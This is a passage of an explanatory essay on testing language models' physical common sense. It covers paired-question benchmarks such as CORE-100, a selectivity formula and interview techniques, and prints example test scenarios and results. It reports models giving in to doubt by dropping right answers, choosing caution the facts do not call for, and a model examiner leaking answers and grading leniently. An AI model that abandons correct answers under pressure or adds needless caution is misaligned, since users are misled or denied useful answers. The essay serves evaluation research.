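Davis chose physical subjects because he thought that AI for science would need a basic understanding of the natural world. He expected many of the questions to be hard because nobody bothers to write such obvious facts down, which is reporting bias again. This was a weaker obstacle than he expected. He admitted that he couldn't be sure any particular question would be hard, and wrote that he would not be very surprised if programs could solve questions like the one about the horses within ten years. Eleven years later, the best models get nearly all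 the elementary questions in *Humanity's First Exam* right on a single try.

Davis's advice about combining facts has held up better. The bleach question and the car wash question both include a misleading detail (being careful in one, the short distance in the other) and require a fact that the question leaves out. His other condition was that the questions be easy for people, which test writers have to measure. The car wash question also looks easy, but many of the people in Rapidata's survey got it wrong.

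### GPT-3 and the dinner table

In August 2020, Davis and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus tested GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model, by writing the beginnings of everyday scenes and having it continue them. In one example from *GPT-3, Bloviator*, the host of a dinner party has a table that is wider than the doorway. A person might turn the table on its side or take off its legs. GPT-3's solution was to remove the door, then cut it in half with a table saw. GPT-3 also added "You are now dead" to a scene in which someone accidentally puts a teaspoon of grape juice in a glass of cranberry juice, can't smell it because of a cold, and drinks it.

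Marcus and Davis wanted to show that a system can write fluently about something it doesn't understand. Physical scenes suit this purpose because readers can see at once that, for example, sawing a door in half won't widen the doorway. But they reported major problems in every area they tested, so the examples are not evidence of a specifically physical weakness. Their sample was also small, and they warned other researchers not to use their prompts as a benchmark.

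The drink is also a doubtful example because GPT-3 was continuing a story, not answering a question. In the story, the drink looks okay, and the person can't smell it and is very thirsty. In fiction, those details usually mean poison. The continuation shows that the model followed the pattern of the story instead of the fact about grape juice, but not that it would have called grape juice poisonous if Marcus and Davis had asked.

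Failures like these also go out of date quickly. *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?* gave GPT-3 the examples that Marcus had published of mistakes by its predecessor, GPT-2, and GPT-3 handled all of them well. *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022) then repeated the 2020 prompts and marked each new reply as a success or a failure. This time, the reply about grape juice began with how the drink would taste. Marking a story in this way is much less exact than marking an answer. Another reply counted as a success because the drinker notices lubricant in the juice and spits it out, although in the same story the lubricant makes the drink "extremely sweet and syrupy", which is unlikely.

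When a newer model gets a published example right, it may be better at such problems in general, or its developer may have trained it on that example. Testers can tell which by asking a new question of the same kind instead of repeating the published one.

### A machine with the intelligence of a toaster

Even perfect exam answers may not show how a system produces them. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation someone could type in an hour, with all the replies written in advance by its programmers. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin that way, picks one and types the next line. Block concluded that the machine would have "the intelligence of a toaster", even though it could converse as sensibly as a person.

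Block considered the objection that nobody could build the machine, and his rough estimate supports it. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answered that this doesn't matter, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies, and a single conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, another philosopher's reply, argues that the machine's lack of intelligence shows in its use of language and not in its inner workings.

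A questioner usually has a more practical problem than defining intelligence, and for that problem the size of Block's machine matters. Dennett was at least right that if a real system gives good answers to questions that are new to it, we can rule out Block's machine as an explanation.

However, a system can avoid working things out without storing every answer. A single rule, such as answering "no" to anything strange, covers an unlimited number of questions about crocodiles. Block suggested a hybrid, with a limited stock of conversations and some tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, which imitated a psychiatrist. The program looked for key words, so if someone typed that their father was afraid of everybody, it could ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Block thought such a hybrid might do as well as most people, who get bored and lose track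 of long conversations.

This is a better comparison for language models. They are far too small to contain all possible conversations, but they can combine remembered answers, shortcuts and some real working out, and a single good answer doesn't show how much of each they used. Questioners can learn more by asking follow-up questions. If there are 20 plausible follow-up questions at each turn, five turns give 3.2 million different conversations and ten turns give about 10 trillion. Nobody can prepare for each of them, and a shortcut that works on the first question is likely to fail on a later one.

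Follow-up questions have to change the facts, not just the wording, because anyone can now look up whether a watermelon folds. A questioner who hears that it doesn't can ask about a paper-thin strip of rind or an inflatable watermelon with the air let out, which both fold, and then about a frozen watermelon, which doesn't. Turing's examiner did the same by moving from a winter's day to Christmas.

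Almost anyone can think of a new everyday physical situation and check a model's answer on the spot, which is the strongest remaining reason to choose such situations. An examiner could question a model about a proof in the same way, but only a mathematician could invent good variations and judge the replies.

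## Paired questions: checking that the answer follows the facts

When a model answers "drive" to the car wash question, it may have taken into account that the car has to be there. But it may instead recommend driving whenever someone mentions a car, choose the more cautious option when it is uncertain, or repeat an answer from its training data. One question isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. A wrong answer is less ambiguous, because a model that tells the owner to walk has not acted on the need to bring the car.

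*The Model Says Walk* presents every question as a minimal pair, two versions that differ in one fact. One pair is about getting a couch home over a short distance, and the edited version replaces the couch with a lamp. The couch needs a vehicle because one person can't carry it home, but the lamp is easy to carry, so walking is the right choice. A model that always recommends the vehicle answers only the couch version correctly.

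### Keeping the edit small

The researchers' first attempt shows why the edit has to be small. Their Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB) has 500 prompts that combine four kinds of salient cue (a short distance, a quick method, a low price or a name that sounds right) with five kinds of hidden prerequisite. In one question, someone needs their car washed before a road trip, and the car wash is five minutes from their apartment. In the edited version, they are picking up a gift card there for a friend's birthday. The car no longer has to be there, but the edit also changes the occasion and the errand, so a different answer could have several causes. In 100 pairs the researchers checked, the two versions differed in length by 10 words on average.

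Their second benchmark, CORE-100, has 100 scenarios, each with two versions that differ in length by at most two words. The cautious option in each scenario is the one the prerequisite calls for, such as using a vehicle for the couch. Five people rated each version. A scenario stayed in only if at least four of the five preferred the cautious option in the original and at least four preferred the other option after the edit. Two auditors also had to agree that only the intended fact had changed.

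Many candidates failed these checks. The researchers dropped a scenario about a swimming pool because household bleach can chlorinate one, and another because many jewelry stores replace watch batteries. They also dropped the road trip question about the car wash, which failed validation even after a rewrite. In Rapidata's survey, more than a quarter of people chose to walk to the car wash, so the raters may have disagreed in the same way. People who write questions may overestimate how obvious a prerequisite is to others.

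### The formula for selectivity

Let *p*_A be the probability that a model chooses the cautious option when the prerequisite applies, and *p*_R the probability that it chooses that option after the edit has removed the prerequisite. Selectivity is the difference:

*S* = *p*_A − *p*_R

A model that always follows the facts has *p*_A = 1 and *p*_R = 0, so *S* = 1. A model that is always cautious has *p*_A = 1 and *p*_R = 1, so *S* = 0, the same score as a model that tosses a coin. Memorizing "drive" doesn't help either, because it raises both probabilities.

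The model is right with probability *p*_A on the original version and 1 − *p*_R on the edited one. The average of the two is called balanced accuracy:

(*p*_A + 1 − *p*_R) / 2 = (1 + *S*) / 2

Tests that use only the original version report *p*_A alone. Subtracting balanced accuracy from *p*_A shows how much they overstate a model's performance:

*p*_A − (1 + *S*) / 2 = (*p*_A + *p*_R − 1) / 2 = (*p*_R − (1 − *p*_A)) / 2

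Here *p*_R is the rate of over-application (caution that the facts don't call for), and 1 − *p*_A is the rate of omission (missed prerequisites). Ordinary accuracy is therefore too high by half the difference between these rates, or too low by that amount if omission is more common.

GPT-5.4 chose the cautious option 91.6% of the time when the prerequisite applied and 30.6% of the time when it didn't. Its selectivity is 0.610 and its balanced accuracy is 0.805. Ordinary accuracy overstates its performance by (0.306 − 0.084) / 2, or 0.111. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a prerequisite, so its score on the original questions alone would be perfect. But it chose the cautious option 18.4% of the time when the prerequisite didn't apply, which gives a selectivity of 0.816 and a balanced accuracy of 0.908.

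The table shows results for all ten models, which answered every question seven times in July 2026, and for the human raters.

| | Cautious when the prerequisite applies (*p*_A) | Cautious when it doesn't (*p*_R) | Selectivity (*S*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.993 | 0.117 | 0.876 |
| Human raters | 0.965 | 0.098 | 0.867 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.964 | 0.121 | 0.843 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.993 | 0.167 | 0.826 |
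| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.184 | 0.816 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.987 | 0.192 | 0.795 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.940 | 0.226 | 0.714 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.901 | 0.249 | 0.652 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.874 | 0.237 | 0.637 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.916 | 0.306 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.804 | 0.394 | 0.410 |

Every model scores between 0.04 and 0.11 higher on ordinary accuracy than on selectivity, and the two measures rank the models differently. Claude Opus 4.6 is first by ordinary accuracy but fourth by selectivity, while DeepSeek R1 moves from fifth to second.

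The human figure is too high because it comes from the same ratings used to choose the scenarios. At least four of five raters had to agree on each version, so on every scenario kept, the raters' *p*_A was at least 0.8 and their *p*_R was at most 0.2, which guarantees a selectivity of at least 0.6. People who had no part in choosing the questions would probably score below 0.867, so the gap between people and the weaker models may be smaller than it looks.

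Ten models and 100 scenarios make 1,000 combinations. In 720 of them, the model's most frequent answer changed correctly with the fact. It was cautious for both versions in 216 and took the shortcut for both in 62. It changed in the wrong direction in only one. When these models went wrong, they almost always gave the same answer to both versions, and unnecessary caution was more than three times as common as a missed prerequisite.

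To interpret *S*, suppose a system works out the prerequisite in a share *q* of scenarios and otherwise follows habit, choosing the cautious option with probability *h*. Then *p*_A = *q* + (1 − *q*)*h* and *p*_R = (1 − *q*)*h*, so *S* = *p*_A − *p*_R = *q*, whatever the value of *h*. Under these assumptions, GPT-5.4 works out the prerequisite in 61% of scenarios and chooses the cautious option in about 78% of the rest.

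A model could get the couch and the lamp right without working out the answer, simply because "couch" often appears near "truck" in text and "lamp" doesn't. Ivanova and colleagues found that models tended to do better on pairs where word associations pointed to the answer, and the same could be true here. High selectivity shows that the answer depends on the edited fact, but a single edit can't show how the model gets from that fact to the answer.

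### Changing the distance

In a separate experiment, the researchers changed a fact that shouldn't matter, the distance to the car wash. They used seven openly available models and measured each one's preference as

*s* = log *p*(walk) − log *p*(drive)

A positive score favors walking and a negative one favors driving. The researchers read the probabilities of the two words directly, so the models wrote no intermediate text. They tried 14 distances from 10 meters to 100 kilometers, both for the car wash and for a trip to a coffee shop, where distance does matter. If a model uses the prerequisite, its score should fall as the distance to the coffee shop grows, but stay flat and below zero for the car wash.

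In all seven models, the car wash curve fell with distance instead of staying flat. It fell much as the coffee shop curve did, with correlations between the two from 0.80 to 0.97. The prerequisite only shifted the curve towards driving, by 2.0 to 10.1 on average. For example, at 10 meters Qwen3-32B scored 8.4 for the coffee shop and 4.9 for the car wash. A score of 4.9 still makes walking about 134 times as probable as driving. The model did not favor driving to the car wash until the distance reached 2 kilometers.

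GPT-OSS-120B was the only model to get the original car wash question right, and it did so in all six phrasings. Yet the prerequisite shifted its curve by only 2.5, about the same as the 2.4 for Qwen3.5-27B, which got all six wrong. GPT-OSS-120B gave the right answer about the car largely because it had only a slight preference for walking, whatever the destination. At 10 meters, it scored 0.9 for the coffee shop, while Qwen3.5-27B scored 6.1.

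The correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, since any two curves that fall steadily will correlate strongly. Some slope may also be reasonable, because a person who says their car wash is 10 meters away might already have parked there, which is less likely at 10 kilometers. But distance also affects models that write something before answering. On HOB, 14 models gave free answers to 19 scenarios in which the researchers varied the strength of the cue. The models averaged 70% with a strong cue, 76% with a medium one and 84% with a weak one.

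The researchers also replaced parts of the car wash question to see which ones mattered. When the replacements reversed the meaning ("100km away" for the distance, "buy a coffee" for the goal), changing the distance had 4 to 38 times as much effect as changing the goal. With vaguer replacements, it had 0.5 to 19 times as much. The 100-kilometer distance is also extreme, so these ratios show at most that distance usually matters more. The researchers treat them only as a rough ranking.

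The results for a gas station were similar. A third errand, to a tire shop 80 meters away, is a doubtful test because the researchers counted driving on a flat tire as correct, even though HOB itself lists this as an example of a plan with an unmet condition.

Models do not always base their answer on distance. When the task was to get a heavy purchase home, four of six models chose the right option at every distance from 50 meters to 50 kilometers, although all four had failed every phrasing of the car wash question. Evidently, they could disregard a short distance when the object was too heavy to carry, but not when it had to be somewhere else.

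### Which prerequisites models miss

CORE-100 shows the same difference. The table gives the average of the ten models for each type of prerequisite.

| Prerequisite | A plan that fails to meet it | *p*_A | *p*_R | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An object must be present | Walking to the car wash | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.54 |
| The method must be capable of the job | Carrying a sofa home on foot | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
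| The conditions for the plan must hold | Driving on a flat tire | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| The place must offer the service | Going to a gas station for a tire repair | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| The steps and timing must be right | Going to a store that is closed | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.72 |

Models were unnecessarily cautious at similar rates for all five types, but they missed prerequisites about presence far more often than the other types. When asked whether someone should walk or drive across the street to have new tires put on their car, the models answered "drive" only 46% of the time on average. Across the presence questions, Llama 4 Scout chose the cautious option 28% of the time and GPT-5.4 47%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro always chose it.

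This is some of the best evidence that models have a physical weakness on typed questions, because every type of question has the same format and passed the same human checks. But the weakness is narrow, since seven of the ten models got at least 97% right on questions about whether someone can carry a sofa, which are just as physical. The models seem to have trouble keeping track of where things have to be, which agrees with the poor results for spatial relations in other tests.

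There are only 16 presence scenarios, and the researchers describe this comparison as exploratory. Part of the weakness could also come from the kind of misleading cue. In HOB, which supplied the plan for CORE-100, presence questions use distance or speed as the misleading cue and never a low price. But the heavy purchase also used distance, so the cue is less likely to be the whole explanation.

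Tang asked models similar brainteasers without an edited version. This omission matters little because the models scored low, and unnecessary caution can't cause a model to leave the car at home. The edited version matters most for interpreting high scores.

### Whether prompting makes models more selective

If models overlook prerequisites, telling them to look for prerequisites might help. The researchers planned 12 comparisons in advance, testing three instructions on each of four models. The instructions were to think step by step, to list the conditions the goal requires, and to break the goal into steps or resources. An instruction improves selectivity only if it raises *p*_A more than *p*_R.

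Only one of the 12 comparisons showed a reliable improvement: the instruction to break down the goal raised DeepSeek R1's selectivity by 0.041. Six of the 12 estimates were negative. Even if no instruction has any effect, 12 independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm, so the researchers applied a stricter threshold. The next strongest result, a drop of 0.056 for GPT-OSS-120B when given the instruction to break down the goal, did not meet that threshold.

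Telling GPT-5.4 to list the conditions raised its *p*_A by 0.004 and its *p*_R by 0.049, so its selectivity fell by about 0.04. A test with only the original questions would have missed this harm. The researchers also tried telling models to imagine that the most prominent resource or place was unavailable. They left this instruction out of the 12 comparisons because it nearly gives away what the pairs test. It raised DeepSeek R1's *p*_R by 0.31 and cut its selectivity from 0.84 to 0.53, while *p*_A barely changed.

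An overall score can rise while the score on one group of questions falls. On HOB, listing the conditions raised the share of prompts that Llama 4 Scout got right in all ten attempts from 51.2% to 57.8%. But on the questions where a prerequisite applied, its score fell from 66.9% to 57.0%. The overall improvement came largely from the edited questions, where its score rose from 28.4% to 58.2%.

A similar instruction more than doubled two models' pass rates on SaliTrap. Every SaliTrap task is impossible, so these gains reflect a rise in *p*_A of about 0.3, which an equal rise in *p*_R would cancel. Wu and colleagues could measure *p*_R by replacing the funnel in their sand problem with a bucket. We also don't know whether Jo's four-step format raised *p*_R, because Jo didn't try it on an errand for which walking was right.

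The two sets of results may both be right, because the models performed very differently without the instruction. The four models in the CORE-100 experiment already chose the cautious option 87% to 100% of the time when they should, which left little room for improvement. Claude Opus 4.6 could have improved only by becoming less cautious. An instruction could help a model that misses most prerequisites but not one that misses few.

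### A grader that enforced a missing prerequisite

CORE-100 asks for one of two options, so software can read the choice directly. Free answers need a grader, and researchers often use another language model. To see how well this works with pairs, the researchers had GPT-5.4 grade 480 responses whose correct marks they already knew, 120 for each of four versions of the questions. (Besides the original and edited versions, CORE-100 has one that states the prerequisite and one that adds an irrelevant clause.)

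GPT-5.4 graded every response twice. In one condition, it saw only the question, the correct answer and the response, and it graded all 480 responses correctly. In the other, it also saw a note about what the scenario was testing, such as "drive-through requires a vehicle". The note described the original version, but the researchers supplied it with all four. GPT-5.4 still graded the other three versions correctly, but on the edited one it marked 95 of the 96 correct answers as wrong because it enforced a prerequisite that no longer applied.

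The true rate of unnecessary caution in those 120 responses was 20%. The faulty marks would have put it at 99%, and anyone relying on them would have concluded that the models almost completely ignored the facts.

This casts doubt on some results in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, an earlier study by three of the same researchers that used Qwen3-32B as its grader. It reports that every instruction made every model more cautious on the edited questions, by 0.28 to 0.65. In the 12 later comparisons, where software read the choices, the change was between −0.03 and 0.05. The earlier study also reports that Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning got at most 4% of the edited questions right. One entry for that model is −2%, which is impossible for a share of correct answers. The two studies used different questions and different scoring, so the grader is a likely but unproven cause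 of the disagreement. Until someone repeats the work with reliable scoring, the earlier study is weak evidence that instructions or extra reasoning make models bring up prerequisites that don't apply.

That doubt doesn't apply to the study's experiments inside two open models, which didn't rely on the grader. For each scenario, the researchers recorded a model's internal activity while it processed a prompt that stated the prerequisite. They then copied part of that activity into the model while it processed the prompt that left the prerequisite out. In Qwen3-14B, this multiplied the odds of the right answer over the shortcut by about 590. When they copied the same activity into the edited prompt, where the prerequisite didn't apply, the odds changed much less. In GPT-OSS-20B, copying had almost no effect on either prompt. So Qwen3-14B can use the information selectively once it reaches the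 right place, but GPT-OSS-20B can't, at least not at the one point in the network that the researchers tried.

### When caution is reasonable

Selectivity gives equal weight to an unnecessary drive and a missing car, but a user wouldn't. Suppose missing a prerequisite causes ten times as much trouble as needless caution. A model that isn't sure whether a prerequisite applies should then choose the cautious option if the chance that it applies is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. Some over-application may therefore be sensible hedging. A user might prefer Claude Opus 4.6, which never missed a prerequisite in CORE-100, to DeepSeek R1, which was more selective but missed 3.6%.

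When a model has to choose between two options, a reasonable doubt looks the same as a failure to notice the edit. In a free answer, the model could express that doubt by saying to carry the lamp home unless it is unusually heavy, or by asking whether the car is already at the car wash.

The wording may also have encouraged caution, since a question that sounds odd may suggest a catch that isn't there. A language model, Claude, drafted the scenarios, and raters found the edited versions less natural than the originals, with average scores of 3.3 to 3.6 out of 5 against 4.0 to 4.2. All the questions are in English, and the right answers are everyday preferences, which may vary between places. Carrying a large purchase home on foot, for instance, may seem less strange in a city where few people drive than it did to these raters.

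## How to question a system interactively about physical situations

Paired questions can show how often a model changes its choice to match an edited fact, but not what else it has worked out about the scene. A questioner can find out more in conversation, as Turing's oral examiner did with the sonnet. But every follow-up question also gives the model new information, which includes the answer if the question is careless.

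### Moving a full fish tank

Suppose someone wants to carry a fish tank across a living room. The tank is 100 centimeters long, 40 wide and 50 high, so when full it holds 200 liters of water, which weigh 200 kilograms. Two people can't safely carry that, and lifting it could crack the glass. Before asking anything, the questioner writes down that a good answer must say to remove most of the water first.

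The first question should be open and shouldn't mention weight. The questioner could ask, "My fish tank is a meter long and full of water. A strong friend is coming at six to help me carry it across the living room. How should we do it?" The short distance and the strong friend make lifting the tank seem reasonable. The questioner saves the reply before typing anything else, because it is the only reply that no follow-up has influenced.

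Next, the questioner asks the same question with "ping-pong balls" in place of "water". The questioner does this in a new conversation because, in the original one, a model might guess that a changed question calls for a changed answer. The balls weigh only about 10 kilograms, so the two friends can carry the tank without emptying it. A model that says to empty the tank in both conversations may be repeating standard advice about aquariums.

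In the first conversation, the questioner asks for a consequence that nobody has mentioned. "We've drained it to a quarter. My friend is holding their end 25 centimeters higher than mine. What changes for me?" The water runs to the lower end, so the person there now carries about two-thirds of the water's weight instead of half. The questioner doesn't say where the water goes, so the model has to work that out.

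To test whether the model tracks changes, the questioner says that the four goldfish are now in a bucket in the kitchen, then spends several turns on power outlets and uneven floors. The questioner then asks, "The tank is full again and the filter is running. Should I sprinkle the food in now?" Nobody has said that the goldfish were moved back, so the model should either say no or ask whether they are in the tank. If it says yes, the questioner asks where the goldfish are, to find out whether the model lost the fact or failed to use it.

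The questioner then asks for the general rule behind the advice to drain the tank. A good answer is to take out heavy contents before lifting a container. To see whether the model can apply the rule, the questioner asks about moving a filing cabinet full of paper and a birdcage with two canaries. The birdcage looks more like the fish tank, since both hold pets, but only the filing cabinet needs emptying.

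Finally, the questioner starts from an abstract claim, "Making something lighter always makes it safer to move", and asks for an everyday case where it is false. One good answer is a bookcase with its lower shelves emptied, which is lighter but more likely to tip over. The questioner can then ask for one change that would make the claim true of that bookcase, such as emptying the upper shelves instead.

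The table shows what we would expect under three of the explanations for physical mistakes. These are inferences, since the explanations' defenders haven't made predictions about fish tanks.

| Question | Text leaves out the obvious | No senses or body | Knowledge goes unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to move the tank | Right, because aquarium owners write about it | Right about draining, weaker on grip and balance | Wrong if the strong friend and short distance dominate |
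| Ping-pong balls instead of water | Wrong more often, because nobody writes about it | Right, because the difference is easy to put into words | Often the same answer as for water |
| One end held higher | Wrong more often, because few people describe it | Wrong more often, because it helps to imagine holding the tank | Right, because the question draws attention to the tilt |
| Feeding the goldfish | Right, because the user has said where they are | Wrong more often, because the model doesn't picture the rooms | Wrong, but right when asked where the goldfish are |
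| Filing cabinet and birdcage | Right, because both objects are familiar | Right if the model has read how heavy they are | Right about the rule, wrong when applying it |
| A case where lighter isn't safer | Mostly well-known examples | Mostly well-known examples | Right, because the request calls for the knowledge directly |

If the fourth explanation is right and physical mistakes are merely easier to see, models should have no special difficulty with any of these questions. To test this, the questioner needs to run a parallel interview on a familiar non-physical subject and mark it just as strictly. For example, the questions could be about a tenant who is going abroad for six months and wants a friend to take over the apartment. The hidden prerequisite is the landlord's permission, which wouldn't be needed if the person owned the apartment. If models do as badly on the lease questions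 as on the fish tank questions, the problem isn't specific to physical situations.

It is useful to ask a model for a rule and then ask it to apply that rule, because models often manage only the first. Mancoridis and colleagues found this gap with concepts such as rhyme schemes, and *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* found it in reasoning about other people's minds. On one of its tests, models were 21 to 72 percentage points better at recognizing what someone knew than at using that to predict or judge behavior. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) used grid puzzles in which a model has to infer a rule from examples and apply it to new cases. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored 63%, and models solved fewer puzzles when they had to get more new cases right. Some of that drop would occur even if the errors were random, just as pass^*k* falls as *k* rises. The stronger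 models did well on spatial ideas such as "above and below" and worse on comparisons between objects.

### Follow-ups that give the answer away

Jo's follow-up about the car wash practically contained the answer. It is safer to start with general prompts and become more specific only if necessary. With the fish tank, the questioner might first ask "Can you say more?", then "Is there anything we should do before lifting it?" and only then "How much does the water weigh?" The record should show how much help the model needed.

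In *Scalable Conversational Assessment*, Challen and Zilles (2026) describe how easily an examiner can get this wrong. They built a system in which two language models examine university students by typed chat. One model talks to the student, while a second, hidden model has the reference answers, keeps score and suggests what to ask next. Students get full credit only for what they volunteer, and less for answers that take a specific question to draw out.

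Before using the system in class, Challen and Zilles tested it on 11 simulated students, some of whom tried to cheat. A language model playing an ignorant student may reveal information from its training data, so they invented a scientific method, the "Korvath Procedure", that could not have been in any model's training data. The system passed all 619 automatic checks.

The model graded real students much more leniently. In a course of 11 students, it gave the top grade to 20 of 40 attempts. When Challen and Zilles had a different model grade the finished transcripts, only 2 attempts got the top grade. The original model also graded more strictly when it reread the transcripts, so the leniency came from grading during the conversation, not from the choice of model.

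Another simulated student, which knew everything but gave only one fact per question, showed how this could happen. The hidden model included terms from the reference answers in its advice, and the interviewer repeated them in its questions to the student. The student received the top grade from the live system but "Needs Improvement", two grades lower, from a later reading of the transcript.

The stricter grades aren't necessarily the right ones. When Challen and Zilles graded ten transcripts themselves, they agreed exactly on only six, and one of them was more lenient than both models that reread the transcripts. But leaked answers are still a problem, and equally so when a person questions a model. The questioner should mark the whole transcript afterwards and give credit only for facts that the model introduced.

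### When doubt changes the answer

Asking "Are you sure?" doesn't hint at the correct answer, but models often change their answers when someone doubts them. A questioner who doubts only wrong answers can't tell whether a model rechecked its reasoning or just gave in.

*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) uses two rates that make the difference measurable. The harmful revision rate, *h*, is the share of right answers that become wrong, and the beneficial revision rate, *b*, is the share of wrong answers that become right. If a model starts with a share *a* of its answers right, its accuracy after the challenge is

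*a*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *a*)*b*

The challenge therefore improves accuracy only if (1 − *a*)*b* is greater than *ah*, which means that *a* must be below *b*/(*b* + *h*).

*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports how often a small Qwen model and a small Llama model changed their answers under several kinds of pressure. They changed right answers to wrong ones 41.8% and 43.1% of the time, respectively, but wrong answers to right ones only 12.5% and 14.0% of the time. At those rates, pressure lowers either model's accuracy unless fewer than about a quarter of its answers were initially right.

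These models may not have been rechecking anything. On a four-option question, a model that switched to another option at random 42% of the time would correct 14% of its wrong answers, because only one of the other three options is right.

When a question has only two options, like the car wash question, every change from a wrong answer is a correction. A model that changed its answer whenever it was challenged would correct all its wrong answers, beating Claude Sonnet 4.5's 19 out of 20 in Jo's test, but it would also abandon all its right ones. The useful measure for such questions is *b* − *h*, which is 0 for a model that switches regardless of whether it was right. Jo didn't challenge right answers, so *h* is unknown.

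The form of the doubt matters too. In the small Qwen model, a bare "Are you sure?" caused more harmful changes than an appeal to authority or emotion, while the small Llama model changed its answers more after an emotional appeal than after bare doubt. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that asserting a wrong answer moved models further from the right one than only expressing doubt did. A questioner should therefore use the same neutral wording every time and never suggest another answer.

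Models also need enough space in their replies to reconsider an answer. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, challenged four open models on multiple-choice questions and varied how much they could write in reply. When Qwen3-4B could write at most 96 tokens, its accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly after the challenge. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43% of its wrong answers, and its overall accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points. A questioner who demands a one-word reply may make a model look more easily swayed than it is.

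A model should change its answer when it gets relevant new information. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes giving in without evidence from correcting a mistake in response to evidence. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* found that the two are hard to separate inside a model, because removing parts of the network to reduce harmful changes nearly always reduced helpful ones as well. The fish tank interview should therefore include challenges with and without new information. If the model has correctly advised draining the tank, it should keep its answer when asked "Are you sure?" but change it when told "I've just looked, and there's only a cup of water in it."

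Testers also need to challenge replies that correctly say a question lacks information. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) reports that every model tested made more errors after a user questioned such a reply. When Claude had got an answerable question wrong, questioning its answer led to the right one in 12% to 24% of cases, depending on how the user asked, and to a new wrong one in 20% to 29%.

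A model's explanation for changing its answer is weak evidence of what caused the change. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), models often dropped right answers after reading wrong assertions attributed to nobody. They justified the change with an argument about the subject in 95% of these cases and mentioned having reconsidered in only 1.4%. A model's initial confidence also did little to predict whether it would give in.

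### Clear scenes, new questions and people to compare with

Some apparent mistakes are reasonable readings of an unclear question. If the fish tank question said "move" instead of "carry", a model might sensibly suggest a wheeled platform, and the questioner might wrongly mark that as missing the point. Only 100 of the 141 candidate scenarios for CORE-100 remained after human checks and selection. *The Model Says Walk* reports that the researchers dropped one because it relied on a rule about passport appointments at post offices that isn't common knowledge. The paper's raters could also answer "both", "neither" or "it depends", which helps reveal ambiguity that a forced choice would hide.

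Before questioning a model, it is therefore worth showing both versions of a scene to about five people who didn't help write it. If two of them would carry the water-filled tank or empty out the ping-pong balls, the scene needs rewriting. The human baseline should come from a second group, who get the same follow-ups in the same order, including those that cast doubt on right answers. Otherwise, a model that loses track of the goldfish after eight turns might seem worse than people who would also have lost track.

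The questions should also be new. Aquarium owners have written a great deal about moving tanks, so correct advice about draining one is weak evidence of understanding. The questions about the ping-pong balls and the goldfish in the bucket are more informative, but only until they become well known.

The questioner can go further by inventing a material, as Challen and Zilles invented a scientific method. For example, the tank could be filled with "torvel", a fluffy packing material that weighs as much as lead. If the model's answer is to carry the tank anyway, it has followed the word "fluffy" instead of the stated weight. This tests whether the model uses the facts it is given, but not its knowledge of ordinary facts about water or glass.

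### How many scenes to use

One long interview can reveal the kinds of mistakes a model makes, but not how often it makes them. To estimate selectivity, a questioner has to average over many scenes. The uncertainty depends on how much the results vary from one scene to another. If *s* is the standard deviation of selectivity between scenes and *n* is the number of scenes, the 95% margin of error is approximately

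±1.96 × *s* / √*n*

With a spread of 0.3 and 20 scenes, the margin is 1.96 × 0.3 / √20, or about ±0.13. To reduce it to ±0.05, the questioner needs (1.96 × 0.3 / 0.05)², or about 138 scenes.

Assuming a spread of 0.3 is fairly optimistic. The intervals that *The Model Says Walk* reports for 100 scenarios imply a spread of about 0.26 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most selective model, and 0.51 for Llama 4 Scout, the least selective.

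| Spread between scenes | Margin with 20 scenes | Scenes needed for ±0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | ±0.11 | 104 |
| 0.30 | ±0.13 | 138 |
| 0.51 | ±0.22 | 400 |

Comparing two models takes even more scenes than measuring one. With 20 scenes and a spread of 0.3, the margin on the difference between the models is about ±0.19 if their results are independent. Giving both models the same scenes narrows this margin if they tend to score lower on the same ones.

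Repeating the same scene in fresh conversations shows whether the model's answer is stable. But 20 repetitions of the fish tank question don't replace 20 different scenes, because they only reduce the uncertainty that comes from randomness in the replies.

The formula also fails when a model makes no mistakes. If the model handles all 20 pairs correctly, the measured spread is 0, so the formula gives a margin of 0, which wrongly implies certainty. A model that fails 14% of such pairs has about a 5% chance of getting 20 in a row right.

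### Letting a model ask the questions

Few people have time for 138 interviews, so researchers have tried using language models as interviewers. In *LLM-as-an-Interviewer* (2024), one model rewrites existing test questions, gives another model feedback on its answers and asks follow-up questions. The paper reports that this reduces the effect of leaked questions and the variation between runs.

*JudgeAgent* (2025) points out that a model can't prepare for questions that don't exist yet. It also criticizes earlier systems for centering each conversation on one question and not matching the difficulty to the model's ability. Its interviewer makes the questions easier or harder depending on the answers. This finds a model's limit faster, but each model gets a different test, so it is no longer fair to compare models by their share of right answers.

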